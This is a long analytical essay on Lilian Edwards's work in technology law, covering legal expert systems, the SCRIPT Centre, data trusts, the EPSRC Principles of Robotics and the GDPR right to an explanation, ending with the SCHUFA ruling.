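# Lilian Edwards's work on technology law and AI regulation, from the SCRIPT Centre to the EU AI Act

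## Edwards, the SCRIPT Centre and internet law before 2010

Lilian Edwards is a Scottish legal scholar who works on the law of the internet and of artificial intelligence. Her standing in AI regulation rests largely on three works. She helped write the UK's Principles of Robotics in 2010. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), she and Michael Veale doubted that a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions would give people much control over them. In 2022 she wrote an opinion on the EU's draft AI Act for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body. The doubt in the 2017 article was already present in her privacy work of 2003 and 2004, which started from the problem that one consumer with a legal right is no match for a multinational company.

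Newcastle University dates Edwards's involvement with law and AI from 1985. She worked at the University of Strathclyde from 1986 to 1988 and at Edinburgh from 1989 to 2006, then held chairs in internet law at Southampton and later Sheffield. In late 2010 she returned to Strathclyde as Professor of E-Governance, and in 2018 she moved to Newcastle, where she is now emerita. The University of Glasgow's profile, *Professor Lilian Edwards*, lists her as an honorary professor. She has also returned to Edinburgh as a visiting scholar. All three AI works came after her time on Edinburgh's staff, which ended four years before the robotics principles.

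### Law written as rules

Edwards's work on AI began with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules and apply them to the facts of a case. Richard Susskind, who co-wrote a well-known British example, described the goal in 1990 as making scarce expertise more widely available. In 1992 Edwards and J. A. K. Huntley published "Creating a civil jurisdiction adviser", about a system for advising on which country's courts may hear a civil dispute. In 1995 she wrote about a second adviser, which covered the rules on who inherits when someone dies without a will. *Prototyping a Legal Decision Support System* (Kingston, Edwards and Hall, 2002) describes a third project, a prototype for Scottish divorce law that people could access over the web.

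Building such a system means turning legislation into "if … then" statements. The most famous British attempt, at Imperial College London, did this for the British Nationality Act. Under one of its rules, roughly, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the UK after the Act took effect and a parent was a British citizen when they were born. The program checks each condition and derives the answer.

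The results disappointed nearly everyone. Leith (2010), in *The rise and fall of the legal expert system*, gave several reasons. Judges interpret legislation in a social setting, and a list of conditions leaves out that interpretation. Lawyers also know how to do a good deal that they cannot state as rules for a programmer. Finding users was also a problem. Developers had hoped to sell legal advice directly to the public, but fear of liability helped stop them. Even Mycin, the medical program that inspired much of the field and worked well within a narrow area in the laboratory, went unused on hospital wards. Leith also blamed the law schools, where many lawyers of the time thought of law as a body of rules and so saw little wrong with the approach.

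Leith was a partisan critic who had attacked the field since the 1980s, and members of the Imperial College group thought he was wrong on most points. His evidence about use is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on a theory of law. He could find very few systems in use outside the laboratory. He wrote that by 2000 most researchers had dropped the term "legal expert system" for the more modest "decision support system". Edwards made a similar change in her titles, using "decision support" in 1995 and again in 2002.

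People can read hand-written rules, an advantage that matters for Edwards's later work. A machine-learning system finds its patterns in data, and often nobody can state the rule it applied.

### The SCRIPT Centre

SCRIPT is Edinburgh Law School's research centre for technology law and intellectual property law. Edwards founded it with Graeme Laurie, Hector MacQueen and Charlotte Waelde, and the four were its first co-directors. The law school's *About the SCRIPT Centre* dates its founding to 1998, when it was called the Shepherd and Wedderburn Centre for Research in Intellectual Property and Technology. *Intellectual Property Law*, also from the law school, gives the same year, but Edwards gave 1999 in a short biography for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The earlier date is probably the better one, though both sources for it come from the same institution.

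According to Edwards's biography, the Arts and Humanities Research Board, which later became the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), made an £850,000 award in 2001. Public funding expanded the SCRIPT Centre and changed its name. On 1 April 2002 it began work as a research-council centre with a longer title, "sadly with the loss of the acronym", as Edwards put it. She ran two of its research streams, one on how European countries were implementing e-commerce legislation and the other on privacy and free expression online.

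Edwards had left by the time of the second grant. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AHRC Research Centre for Studies in Intellectual Property and Technology Law*, the grant was worth £2,095,452 and ran from April 2007 to June 2012. The centre's researchers in that period concluded that legislation on new technology is often "too much too late", a punitive reaction to the latest panic. They also criticised the weight that technology law and medical law place on informed consent.

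AHRC funding stopped in 2012 (Brown, Harmon and Waelde, 2015, in *SCRIPT*), but the centre continued. It again uses the acronym SCRIPT, which the law school now expands as the Scottish Research Centre for IP and Technology Law. Its subjects include AI and "algorithmic justice", data protection, online media and the use of technology in legal practice. Edinburgh Law School lists recent projects on the governance of autonomous systems, the security of smart homes and the right to repair connected devices. The centre has an associated open-access journal, SCRIPTed.

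### Textbooks and GikII

By the time the centre opened, Edwards had mostly moved from using computers for legal work to studying the law about computers. Her WIPO biography dates the change to about 1996 and lists her subjects as pornography, libel, spam, internet service providers' liability for what their customers post, cross-border jurisdiction, privacy and consumer protection.

These were also the subjects of *Law and the Internet*, the textbook she edited with Waelde in 1997, 2000 and 2009. She edited its successor, *Law, Policy and the Internet*, alone in 2018. The subtitle of one of her chapters in it, "From Spam and Cookies to Big Data, Machine Learning and Profiling", is a fair summary of how the field had changed. She edited the second edition, published in 2026, with Lachlan Urquhart and Catalina Goanta. Edinburgh Law School, in its notice *Book Launch*, describes 14 chapters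 with a particular emphasis on regulating AI, platforms and information, and plans a launch event for 10 December 2026. Edwards and Zihao Li wrote the chapter on data protection law and AI.

Lawyers' view of internet companies changed over the same years. In Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview* (2025), Edwards recalled that early internet law treated service providers as neutral and rather benevolent middlemen who could hardly be blamed for what users posted. She said people began to see the platforms as opaque and powerful around 2003 to 2005. She was recalling this two decades later, but her account fits the title of her chapter on the subject in the 2009 textbook, "The Rise and Fall of Online Intermediary Liability".

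In 2006 Edwards and Andres Guadamuz held the first GikII workshop in Edinburgh. GikII (pronounced "geeky") is an annual European meeting on law, technology and popular culture. Its name is a pun on the Legal Information Institutes, free online libraries of legal materials whose names end in "LII". Speakers have discussed robots, virtual worlds, fan fiction and tattoos. Edwards takes science fiction seriously because, as she told Solicitors Journal, popular stories are a good guide to what people fear, even though they predict the future poorly. When she tells students or policymakers that a policing system resembles the "pre-crime" unit in *Minority Report*, they understand at once.

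### Data trusts

European data protection law covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. That person is the data subject, and the organisation that decides how and why to use the data is the controller. In 2003 and 2004 Edwards argued that this law was failing the data subjects it was meant to protect.

Edwards (2003), a short conference paper, reviewed the available remedies. Neither law nor voluntary codes had given shoppers confidence, and nobody had the money or political power to enforce them across a global network. She thought P3P, a technical standard for matching a website's privacy policy with a user's preferences, failed for the same reasons. She proposed borrowing from the law of trusts instead.

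In a trust, one person (the settlor, or in Scotland the truster) hands property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but has to manage it for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. Trustees owe a fiduciary duty, a strict obligation of loyalty that bars them from putting their own interests first. A customer who gives personal data to a company is in a somewhat similar position, having handed over something of value without being able to see what happens to it. Edwards proposed reasoning as if the company were a trustee, although ordinary data protection law doesn't make it one.

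Edwards set out the full proposal in "Reconstructing consumer privacy protection on-line", which combined the trust analogy with a scheme from copyright. William Fisher of Harvard had suggested another way to pay copyright holders at a time when file sharing was making copyright very hard to enforce. Edwards wanted a "privacy tax" on the profits of companies that collect and process data. The money would pay for better public enforcement, privacy software and no-fault compensation. To be compensated, a victim would have to show a recognised privacy harm but not that a particular company had been careless. In return, businesses would have less data protection paperwork. Her privacy work won the Barbara Wellberry Memorial Prize that year.

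Suppose a spam campaign costs each recipient 50 pence in wasted time, and bringing a legal claim costs £100. No sensible person would sue, but if the campaign reached ten million people, it did £5 million of damage and the sender paid for none of it. The scheme's levy makes the industry pay without ten million lawsuits. The levy provides most of the practical benefit, and the trust analogy mainly explains why the companies owe anything.

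Later writers used the term "data trust" for other purposes. Porcaro (2021), in *In trust, data*, credits Edwards with coining it in 2004. Lau, Penner and Wong (2020) trace the idea instead to conversations between the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence and a barrister, which Lawrence wrote about in 2016. Both histories can be true, since the proposals are quite different. Edwards's involved a tax on data collectors, while Lawrence wanted data subjects to pool their data in a mutual organisation that would set conditions on its use. He and Sylvie Delacroix developed this in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), where trustees use their members' legal rights over data to negotiate on the members' behalf. A 2017 report for the UK government had recommended data trusts as a way for organisations to share data with AI developers.

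It was also unclear whether a trust could hold data at all. Hardinges wrote in *Data trusts in 2020* that legal advisers to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that ran early pilots, thought existing law did not let data become trust property. The law professor Ben McFarlane replied that a trust could hold people's rights over data even if it could not hold the data itself. Porcaro sees no legal bar but makes a more practical objection. A trust protects an asset by controlling access to it, which achieves little if a company can get the same information elsewhere. He also doubts that a decision about data affects only the group that made it. If someone refuses to share their data, a company can still learn a lot about them from similar people who agreed.

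Edwards herself has largely given up on data trusts as a legal form. In the October 2025 interview she said they were hard to explain and implement, and too tied up with the argument over whether data is property. She noted that the EU's Data Governance Act provides a structure for "data altruism", in which people donate data to good causes, but she had seen very little evidence of it producing transformative projects.

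Edwards still supports the principle of collective data rights, and gives Uber as an example. The company was not open about how it set pay, so drivers working with James Farrar and the group Worker Info Exchange used apps to record their own trips, then bargained with the combined data, without a trustee or a tax. It is a good example but a favourable one, because drivers deal with the same company every day and have wages at stake, which gives them a reason to organise. The 2004 scheme was meant to help people who had each received three spam emails, and they have no such reason.

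### The GDPR, its articles and its recitals

The EU has since replaced the law that Edwards called outdated in 2004 with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Edwards now thinks the rules are broadly fit for purpose and describes them as a manual of good practice: have a reason for collecting data, don't reuse it for something else, keep it accurate, and don't keep it forever. Enforcement, already half of her argument in 2003, was her main complaint in 2025. She called it timid in Ireland, where most of the big American technology companies have their European regulator.

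Like other EU laws, the GDPR contains both articles and recitals. The articles create rights and duties that a person can rely on in court. The recitals are numbered passages in the preamble that give the reasons for the law. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but nobody can enforce a right that appears only in a recital.

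## The Principles of Robotics, 2010 to 2017

The Principles of Robotics, Edwards's first work on AI regulation, consist of five rules and seven messages for people who design, sell and use robots. Their central idea is that a human is always responsible for what a robot does. They had even less legal force than a recital. Edwards was one of fourteen authors, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research, put the text on its website in 2011.

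### The retreat of September 2010

The EPSRC held a retreat on robotics in September 2010 with the AHRC, the research council that had earlier funded the SCRIPT Centre. Edwards described it on 1 October in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010), a post on the blog she wrote as "Pangloss". She attended as a legal expert, with roughly eighteen other experts from fields including robotics, philosophy, journalism and performance. They included the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson.

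In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), Bryson recalled that research council officials feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and saw this as a severe threat to the economy. Edwards made the same comparison and blamed an inherited fear of the runaway killer robot, from Frankenstein to *The Terminator*. She also thought the timing mattered. Sophisticated robots had mostly worked in industrial areas away from people, but companies were starting to put them in homes and hospitals, among children and frail elderly people.

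Nobody had asked the group for a document, but Bryson wrote that the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day drafting one. By her account, the participants themselves insisted that a robot is never the responsible party and that nobody should deceive users about what it can do, though they expected some robotics researchers to dislike both points. Their insistence suggests that the document was more than public relations for the retreat's funders.

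Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story, were the obvious starting point. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself. Each law applies only when it does not conflict with the ones before it. In *Principles of robotics*, the formal publication of the 2011 text, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) objected that no robot could know every way a person might come to harm, or follow every order, when even people get confused about what instructions mean. Asimov's own stories showed that the laws had loopholes.

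Their main objection was that Asimov's laws bind the robot, as if it were a person, when real laws have to bind the people who make and use it. Edwards said this came to her at the retreat "like a conceptual lightbulb", and thanked Winfield for the idea of writing laws for roboticists instead of robots.

### From three laws to five rules

Edwards wrote three laws on the back of an envelope, which the group then worked on together. The comparison below paraphrases both her version and the published rules.

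| Subject | Edwards, October 2010 | Published rules, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Robots are multi-use tools. Do not design them only or mainly to kill, except for national security. | The same, with "kill or harm humans" in place of "kill". |
| Responsibility | Humans are responsible for what robots do. Design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as practicable. | Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. The duty to comply is the same. |
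| Safety | Robots are products. Design them by processes that assure safety and security, which may include a reasonable ability to protect themselves. | The same, without the words on self-protection. |
| Deception | None | Robots are manufactured artefacts. Do not exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design; make it plain that the robot is a machine. |
| Attribution | None | Someone must be identifiable as the person legally responsible for a robot. |

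Edwards credited the rules on deception and attribution to a small subgroup that included Winfield and Bryson, but she also wrote of "the two we added", so she probably had some part in them. The rest is recognisably her work. The wider wording on weapons covers robots built to injure people as well as those built to kill.

Edwards's version of the safety rule had allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity", which loosely resembles Asimov's law of self-protection. Boden and colleagues explained that the group deleted similar wording because they did not want anyone to arm a robot to defend itself, for example with a built-in taser to deter thieves. They knew that this was stricter than existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without a reasonable excuse.

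### The reasoning behind the rules

The group compared robots with guns and knives. Farmers shoot pests, and most societies control guns without banning them. Because a determined user could use almost any robot for violence, the rule concerns the designer's purpose. When Winfield announced the draft in *Revisiting Asimov* (2011), one reader objected that the exception for "national security" could mean anything. Winfield replied that he liked this part least, but armies were already using such robots and the group hoped that the engineers who built them would accept the other rules. Bryson said that most of those present had pacifist wishes but did not want to open with a principle that everyone knew to be false. In a note added in 2023, she said the rule kept lethal robots out of policing. The group wrote that killing people outside warfare is clearly wrong, but the rule does not mention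 the police, and a government could argue that some police work is national security.

The rule on responsibility and existing law mentions privacy because designers are not lawyers and may overlook it. The group's example was a care robot that records a vulnerable patient day and night and sends the data to a hospital. The recordings may be medically useful, but the patient also has a right to privacy and to refuse treatment. The designer therefore has to think about how long to keep the data and whether to provide an off-switch. Owners have duties too, such as a parent's duty to supervise a child playing with a robot.

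The safety rule puts robots under the regime of standards, testing and safety marks that already covers toasters and toys. The group wanted the industry to adopt public standards quickly, including for protection against hackers. Bryson thought the rule was also meant to stop manufacturers from claiming that robots are unique to escape the same liability they would have for a car or a power tool.

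The group found the rule on deception the hardest to write. They had no objection to robot companions for people who can't keep a pet, but worried that once an owner was attached to one, the manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs or desires and charge the family to satisfy them. The rule therefore allows a robot to give the impression of intelligence, but anyone who deals with it should be able to find out what it really is. The group suggested a visible bar code or a public database for this, but didn't settle on either.

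Some roboticists objected that deception is necessary, because a companion robot can only relieve loneliness if its owner half believes in it. Bryson replied that this claim should be tested by experiment. She doubted it, because people become attached to characters they know are fictional. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, used similar evidence against the rule. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched simple shapes move around a screen described them as living beings with intentions. If people respond this way to shapes, labelling a robot as a machine may not protect them much. The two arguments are compatible, since deception may be unnecessary and honest design may still leave a lonely person open to exploitation. The rule would protect lonely people better if it also restricted what companies may sell them by using their attachment to a robot.

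The group modelled attribution on the British register of car keepers. They thought robots were more like cars than like cats, whose owners don't have to register, because an injured person needs to find somebody who can stop the robot and pay compensation. They suggested a licence and register, perhaps only for robots that roam outside the home or work in places such as schools, or else a searchable online licence for every robot. Bryson's example was a car that smashes into your house. You can trace the owner from the number plate even if the car is empty, and you should be able to do the same with a robot.

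The rules came with seven messages for robotics researchers. These encouraged responsible research and high standards, collaboration with lawyers, social scientists and artists, and attention to public fears. They also raised the question of whether some robot software should stay closed rather than be released as open source, and committed researchers to contacting journalists who got a story wrong.

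### Can a human always be responsible?

Edwards herself raised the hardest problem for the principles. Negligence depends on what a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and a robot that learns may behave after a few months in ways that nobody foresaw. A reader of her blog argued that it might then be unreasonable to blame any individual or even any company. Another reader wrote on Winfield's blog that responsibility becomes "smeared" across the operator, the software designer and whoever drew up the machine's moral standards.

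The group answered that the law already has ways to divide liability, for instance between a designer and a user who modified the robot, and that a register helps the victim begin a claim. This answers only part of the objection, because finding the registered keeper doesn't prove that the keeper did anything wrong. Winfield gave a better reply by comparing autonomous robots to domestic animals, which people expect to be safe without expecting them to make moral judgements. Edwards also listed liability for animals among the models lawyers could use, along with negligence and product liability, though she thought the results might need adjusting. The law can make an animal's keeper pay for the harm it does without proof that the keeper was careless. On this view, "humans are responsible" is a decision about who should pay, and lawmakers can make it whether or not anyone could have predicted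 the accident.

An anonymous reader asked why anyone needed new rules when a court could hold owners or designers liable for their robots. Edwards largely agreed. She said that only the rules on deception and attribution went beyond existing law, and only slightly. The rules were meant as "a blueprint for designers and users", and above all as a way to reassure the public, not as legislation or advice to lawyers.

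Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, makes that defence harder to accept. Müller, a philosopher, complained that the rules mix existing legal duties with ethical requests and phrase both as things people "should" do, so a designer might conclude that compliance is optional. The words "as far as is practicable" make this worse, since no one may obey the law only as far as is practicable. Lawyers would know which duties bind, but Edwards wanted to guide people who do not. Müller also criticised the phrase "the person with legal responsibility", since a company can be a legal person and several parties can be liable at once. This is a smaller fault, because the group says in its commentary that liability can be shared.

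### The 2016 workshop

Müller and Prescott wrote for a workshop that the AISB, a British society for AI research, held in Sheffield on 4 April 2016. The organisers, who included Winfield and Bryson, asked whether the principles were still correct, broad enough and useful in practice. They received fourteen commentaries. Participants then voted on fourteen changes or additions. In *Ethical principles of robotics* (2017), Prescott and Szollosy report that nine passed, although their breakdown shows a majority for only seven. Everyone agreed that the principles needed amending.

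Several critics thought the principles too narrow. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, drew the five rules as a diagram and concluded that they overlap, are probably insufficient and miss the real challenges of future robotics research. The rules overlap because one covers human responsibility and another the duty to identify the responsible human. This does little harm in a document meant for discussion, but the charge of insufficiency is more serious. *Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* found no clear and flexible definition of a robot in them, a gap that one of Edwards's readers had spotted in 2010 by asking whether a watch would count. According to the University of Oxford's summary, Paula Boddington's commentary adds that a robot's safety depends on its task and setting, so the duties of designers and users may need separate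 treatment.

Prescott's deeper objection was to the statement that robots are "just tools". He accepted that most robots of the time were little more than that, but argued that the group had turned a fact about current machines into a claim about all possible ones. If a future robot could suffer, people who had learned to regard it as a tool might not notice. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, thought the group had started from an inadequate idea of what it means to be human. Meanwhile, a draft report to the European Parliament proposed new legal categories for robots, including one that might have made some of them "electronic persons".

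Bryson replied that the principles were about current products and law. She also argued on ethical grounds that robots should remain tools. Manufacturers build robots and customers own them, and owning a person is wrong, so nobody should build a robot that is like a person. Because this argument is about what to build, it does not help anyone who has built such a machine by accident, the case that worried Prescott.

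Despite the unanimous vote, Boden and colleagues left the principles unchanged in 2017, apart from small editorial corrections. The group had called them "a living document" in 2011. Bryson thought policy should be harder to change than to write, and that any replacement should have at least as much expert work behind it.

### Uptake

The clearest practical result is British Standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Bryson (2016) said that the principles had "heavily influenced" it, for example in treating deception and anthropomorphism as hazards. Neither she nor Winfield was neutral, since he belonged to the working group that wrote the standard and she attended some of its meetings. But the wording supports them. Digital Trends quoted two sentences from the standard that closely match the published rules, one against designing robots mainly to kill or harm and one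 on finding out who is responsible for a robot. The standard also goes further, covering robot addiction and self-learning systems that exceed their remit, according to the Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016). The British Standards Institution has since withdrawn the 2016 edition, and BSI (2023) describes a revised one meant to help users identify ethical risks better.

Boden and colleagues also pointed to a citation of the principles in an influential 2015 *AI Magazine* article by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. The citation shows that researchers knew of the principles, but it is weak evidence that anyone followed them.

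In her 2023 note, Bryson wrote that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted the "same five principles" in 2019, in a slightly different order and with improvements such as a mention of sustainability. By her account, the OECD replaced the rule on weapons with a principle on human well-being.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) resembles the British rules on four subjects. It calls for respect for law and human rights, including privacy; for people to know when they are dealing with an AI system; for AI to be safe and secure; and for those who develop or operate it to be accountable. It has no rule on weapons and no register of responsible persons, but it covers discrimination and inequality, among other matters that the British group left out. The OECD's history of the text credits an expert group of more than fifty people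 and does not mention the British principles. The resemblance is weak evidence that the OECD drew on those principles, because two groups of experts could easily arrive at safety and accountability separately.

The two documents differ most on transparency. Under the British rule, a user can find out that a robot is a machine and perhaps what its maker built it to do. Under the 2019 OECD text, people harmed by an AI system should also get plain information about the factors and logic behind its output, so that they can challenge it.

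## The right to an explanation, from 2017 to the present

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in a short paper for a machine-learning workshop that the GDPR contained a "right to an explanation" of decisions made by algorithms. The press took up the idea, to the surprise of some European data protection lawyers. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues replied that the regulation contained no such right.

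Edwards wrote "Slave to the Algorithm?" with Michael Veale, then a doctoral researcher at University College London and the pair's machine-learning specialist. Edwards and Veale thought the GDPR might support some kind of right to an explanation, though on a weak legal basis. They argued more broadly that even a secure right would usually be the wrong remedy. The EU's highest court has since settled several of their legal doubts in favour of the right, but their doubt about how much one person can do with an explanation has held up better.

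### Articles 22 and 15

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It is based on a 1995 provision that lawyers had mostly ignored. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

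That list omits explanation, which appears only in Recital 71, where the list is repeated with an added right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Wachter and colleagues argued from earlier drafts that legislators had deliberately left it out of the article. Edwards and Veale pointed out that, oddly, a person would get the explanation only where the main right no longer applied, for instance because they had agreed to the automation.

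The word "solely" causes more trouble in practice. Most machine-learning systems that seriously affect people only inform a human's decision. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in the risk scores that American courts used, but those scores were officially only advice to judges. People often defer to a machine, so the human's part may be nominal, and in 2017 regulators were still working out how much human involvement was enough. It was also unclear whether a model makes a "decision" at all, since it usually produces a classification or an estimate that a person then acts on.

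Article 15(1)(h) looked more promising. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and it is an article, so a court can enforce it. Edwards and Veale saw three difficulties:

- **Timing.** Wachter and colleagues doubted that the provision covered more than a general description of the system, of the kind a company could give before it processed anyone's data. Edwards and Veale replied that Article 15 concerns data a company already holds, so it could reach a decision already made.
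- **Scope.** The provision refers to the decisions covered by Article 22, which might import the "solely" restriction. Edwards and Veale thought not, because the duty applies "at least" to those decisions.
- **Trade secrets.** Recital 63 protects them, although it adds that a company may not use them to refuse all information. Edwards and Veale suspected that a similar exception explained why hardly anyone had used the 1995 version of the right.

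### Sweeney's adverts

Edwards and Veale tested the law on well-known cases of algorithmic harm. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard searched for 2,184 racially associated names and recorded the adverts Google AdSense delivered on two websites. Names such as DeShawn and Jermaine drew far more adverts containing the word "arrest" than names associated with white people. On one site, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to draw an advert suggesting an arrest record.

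No human chose the adverts, so the case passes the "solely" test. But the adverts did not change anyone's legal status, and it is hard to show that they significantly affected Sweeney herself, who could ignore the one she saw. The more obvious injury was to black people as a group, and the GDPR gives its rights to individuals. She might have had a better claim if the system had used data about race, for which Article 22 has stricter rules. But the system may have inferred race from ordinary data, and she could not have found out without the explanation she was seeking.

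Sweeney found the pattern by comparing results across thousands of names. An explanation of a single advert shown to one person would probably not have revealed it. Her study is therefore good evidence for the value of outside testing as well as for the limits of Article 22.

### What a computer scientist can explain

Edwards and Veale divided explanations into two types. A model-centric explanation gives everyone the same information about the model as a whole: what its designers intended, what data they trained it on, how well it performs and for whom, how they tested it, and roughly how it turns inputs into outputs. A subject-centric explanation, which comes in four kinds, starts from one person's data and describes how the model behaves on similar data.

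An example with an invented lender and invented figures shows the difference. The lender approves a loan if twice the applicant's income, in thousands of pounds, plus the number of months of account history is at least 100. An applicant with an income of £35,000 and 20 months of history scores 2 × 35 + 20 = 90, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Kind of subject-centric explanation | Question | Answer for this applicant |
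|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based | What change would have altered the result? | £5,000 more income, or 10 more months of history |
| Case-based | Which past records are most like mine? | Someone with £36,000 and 19 months, who scored 91 |
| Demographic-based | What are people who got the same result like? | Mostly people with under £40,000 and under two years of history |
| Performance-based | How reliable is the result for people like me? | In tests the rule was wrong for 12% of similar borrowers, against 5% overall |

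The sensitivity-based answer is short, and the applicant can act on it. Edwards and Veale also cited a 1987 experiment in which subject-centric explanations helped people complete tasks better than model-centric ones, even when both gave the same amount of information. They wanted people to be able to try different inputs and learn how the system behaved, as some credit-score websites already allowed.

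This becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. If the lender sorts each of two variables into ten bands, there are 100 possible kinds of applicant. With 20 variables, there are 10^20. The relationships also stop being simple. An applicant might win approval by either raising or lowering their income, and would reasonably want to know why. LinkedIn has claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on each user. Many variables in such systems have no everyday meaning, such as how long someone takes to click or what they type and then delete. Telling someone that a slightly slower click would have changed the result is accurate but useless to them.

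Another problem is that subject-centric explanations may be less accurate for unusual applicants. Such an explanation is usually a simplified model of one region of the real model, and simplifying smooths over unusual cases. People who think a system has misjudged them are probably more likely than average to be unusual cases, so the explanation may be least accurate for those who most want it. Edwards and Veale raised this as a worry and said that nobody had done the research to test it.

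There are also two ways to produce an explanation. A decompositional method opens the model and examines its parts, which is easy for some models but hard for the large neural networks behind modern AI. A pedagogical method sends the model many inputs and builds a simpler model of its answers, without opening the original. Edwards and Veale liked the pedagogical method because it might get around trade secrecy.

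Edwards and Veale knew that researchers had copied commercial models through repeated queries, but thought that explanations confined to the region around one person would reveal much less. This is true only for complicated models. Someone querying the invented lender would find that approval starts at £40,000 with 20 months of history and at £35,000 with 30 months. If they know the rule is a weighted sum, they can work out the whole rule from those two points.

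### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale used the term "transparency fallacy" for the belief that explanations give people control, and compared it with consent online. Consent is supposed to let people decide who uses their data, but in practice they tick a box under a privacy policy that they have not read and cannot negotiate, and the company gains a legal justification for what it wanted to do anyway. A right to an explanation could fail in the same way, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use even a good explanation. It might be worse than consent, since the explanation itself may make no sense.

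Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, added that ordinary requests for one's own data already take enormous persistence, and that mainly journalists and company insiders use them effectively. They also argued that bias may be visible only across all of a system's users, so a person can receive a full and honest explanation without learning that the system discriminates.

Some victims do not want an explanation. Mario Costeja González, who won the "right to be forgotten" case against Google in 2014, wanted an old newspaper notice about his debts removed from searches for his name. He apparently had no interest in why Google ranked it so highly. But Edwards and Veale accepted that an explanation could help someone overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare, which is a large concession because these are among the most important decisions that algorithmic systems influence.

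Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles made the strongest case for the right in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). Starting from the articles of the GDPR, they argued that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the data subject, who usually has no technical training, and must at least enable that person to exercise their rights. They also rejected a sharp division between explaining a system and explaining a decision. An applicant to the invented lender, for instance, can work out exactly why they failed if they know the formula and their own figures.

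This answers Wachter and colleagues well and gives explanation a clear purpose. It only partly answers the transparency fallacy, because an applicant who understands a refusal may still be unable to afford to challenge it. In 2017 Edwards and Veale were arguing by analogy from consent and freedom of information, since the GDPR did not yet apply and nobody had tried to use its new provisions.

### "A right to better decisions"

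Edwards and Veale looked for remedies elsewhere in the GDPR, starting with two other individual rights. The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted in some circumstances, but deleting one record hardly changes a trained model, because designers deliberately stop models from depending on single cases. A person would need to persuade many similar people to withdraw their data at the same time. The right to data portability lets people move their data to another company, perhaps one whose model they prefer. However, consumers rarely bother to switch energy suppliers, and European regulators had advised that the right does not cover what a company infers about someone. Both rights, like the right to an explanation, have the weakness of relying on individuals to act.

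In the 2018 article, subtitled "From a 'Right to an Explanation' to a 'Right to Better Decisions'?", Edwards and Veale wanted to catch bad systems before they hurt anyone, and to let organisations challenge them afterwards. They placed most hope in impact assessments, which the GDPR requires before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. An organisation whose assessment shows a high risk it has not reduced must consult the data protection regulator, which can ban the system. Organisations must also follow data protection by design, which means building safeguards in from the start.

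Neither measure guarantees a fair system. Organisations do not have to publish their assessments, and legislators moved an explicit reference to discrimination from a draft article to the recitals. Edwards and Veale also feared that organisations would fill in more forms without changing their systems.

Certification could cover the software or the people and procedures around it, with different standards for housing, policing and advertising. Privacy certification had a poor record. Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and the American privacy certifier TRUSTe had a history of overlooking its members' breaches.

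Regulators can investigate on everyone's behalf after the event, but Edwards and Veale described them as badly underfunded and short of technical staff. The GDPR also lets a person authorise a non-profit body to bring a complaint, and lets each country decide whether such bodies may act without authorisation, which the British government was unwilling to allow. Edwards and Veale thought watchdogs would also need access to models and data, and suggested secure facilities like those where researchers study confidential statistics.

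They did not dismiss explanation, and praised a 2016 French law for improving on the GDPR. The law covers decisions that an algorithm only supports, and can require officials to disclose how much weight each factor had in a person's case, but it applies only to public administration. They also found one of the world's most advanced explanation rights in the intelligence services part of a British bill, but national security exemptions meant that probably nobody would ever use it.

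### The Court of Justice

The first major ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

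In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. The judges reasoned that if only the bank made a decision, it would have to disclose information it generally lacked, while the credit agency, SCHUFA, would hold that information with no duty to disclose it. They also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

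This settles that a model's output can be a "decision". It also weakens the doubt about "solely", since a score can now fall under the law even when a bank employee is involved at the end of the process. A judge who gives a risk score real but limited weight is probably still making a human decision.

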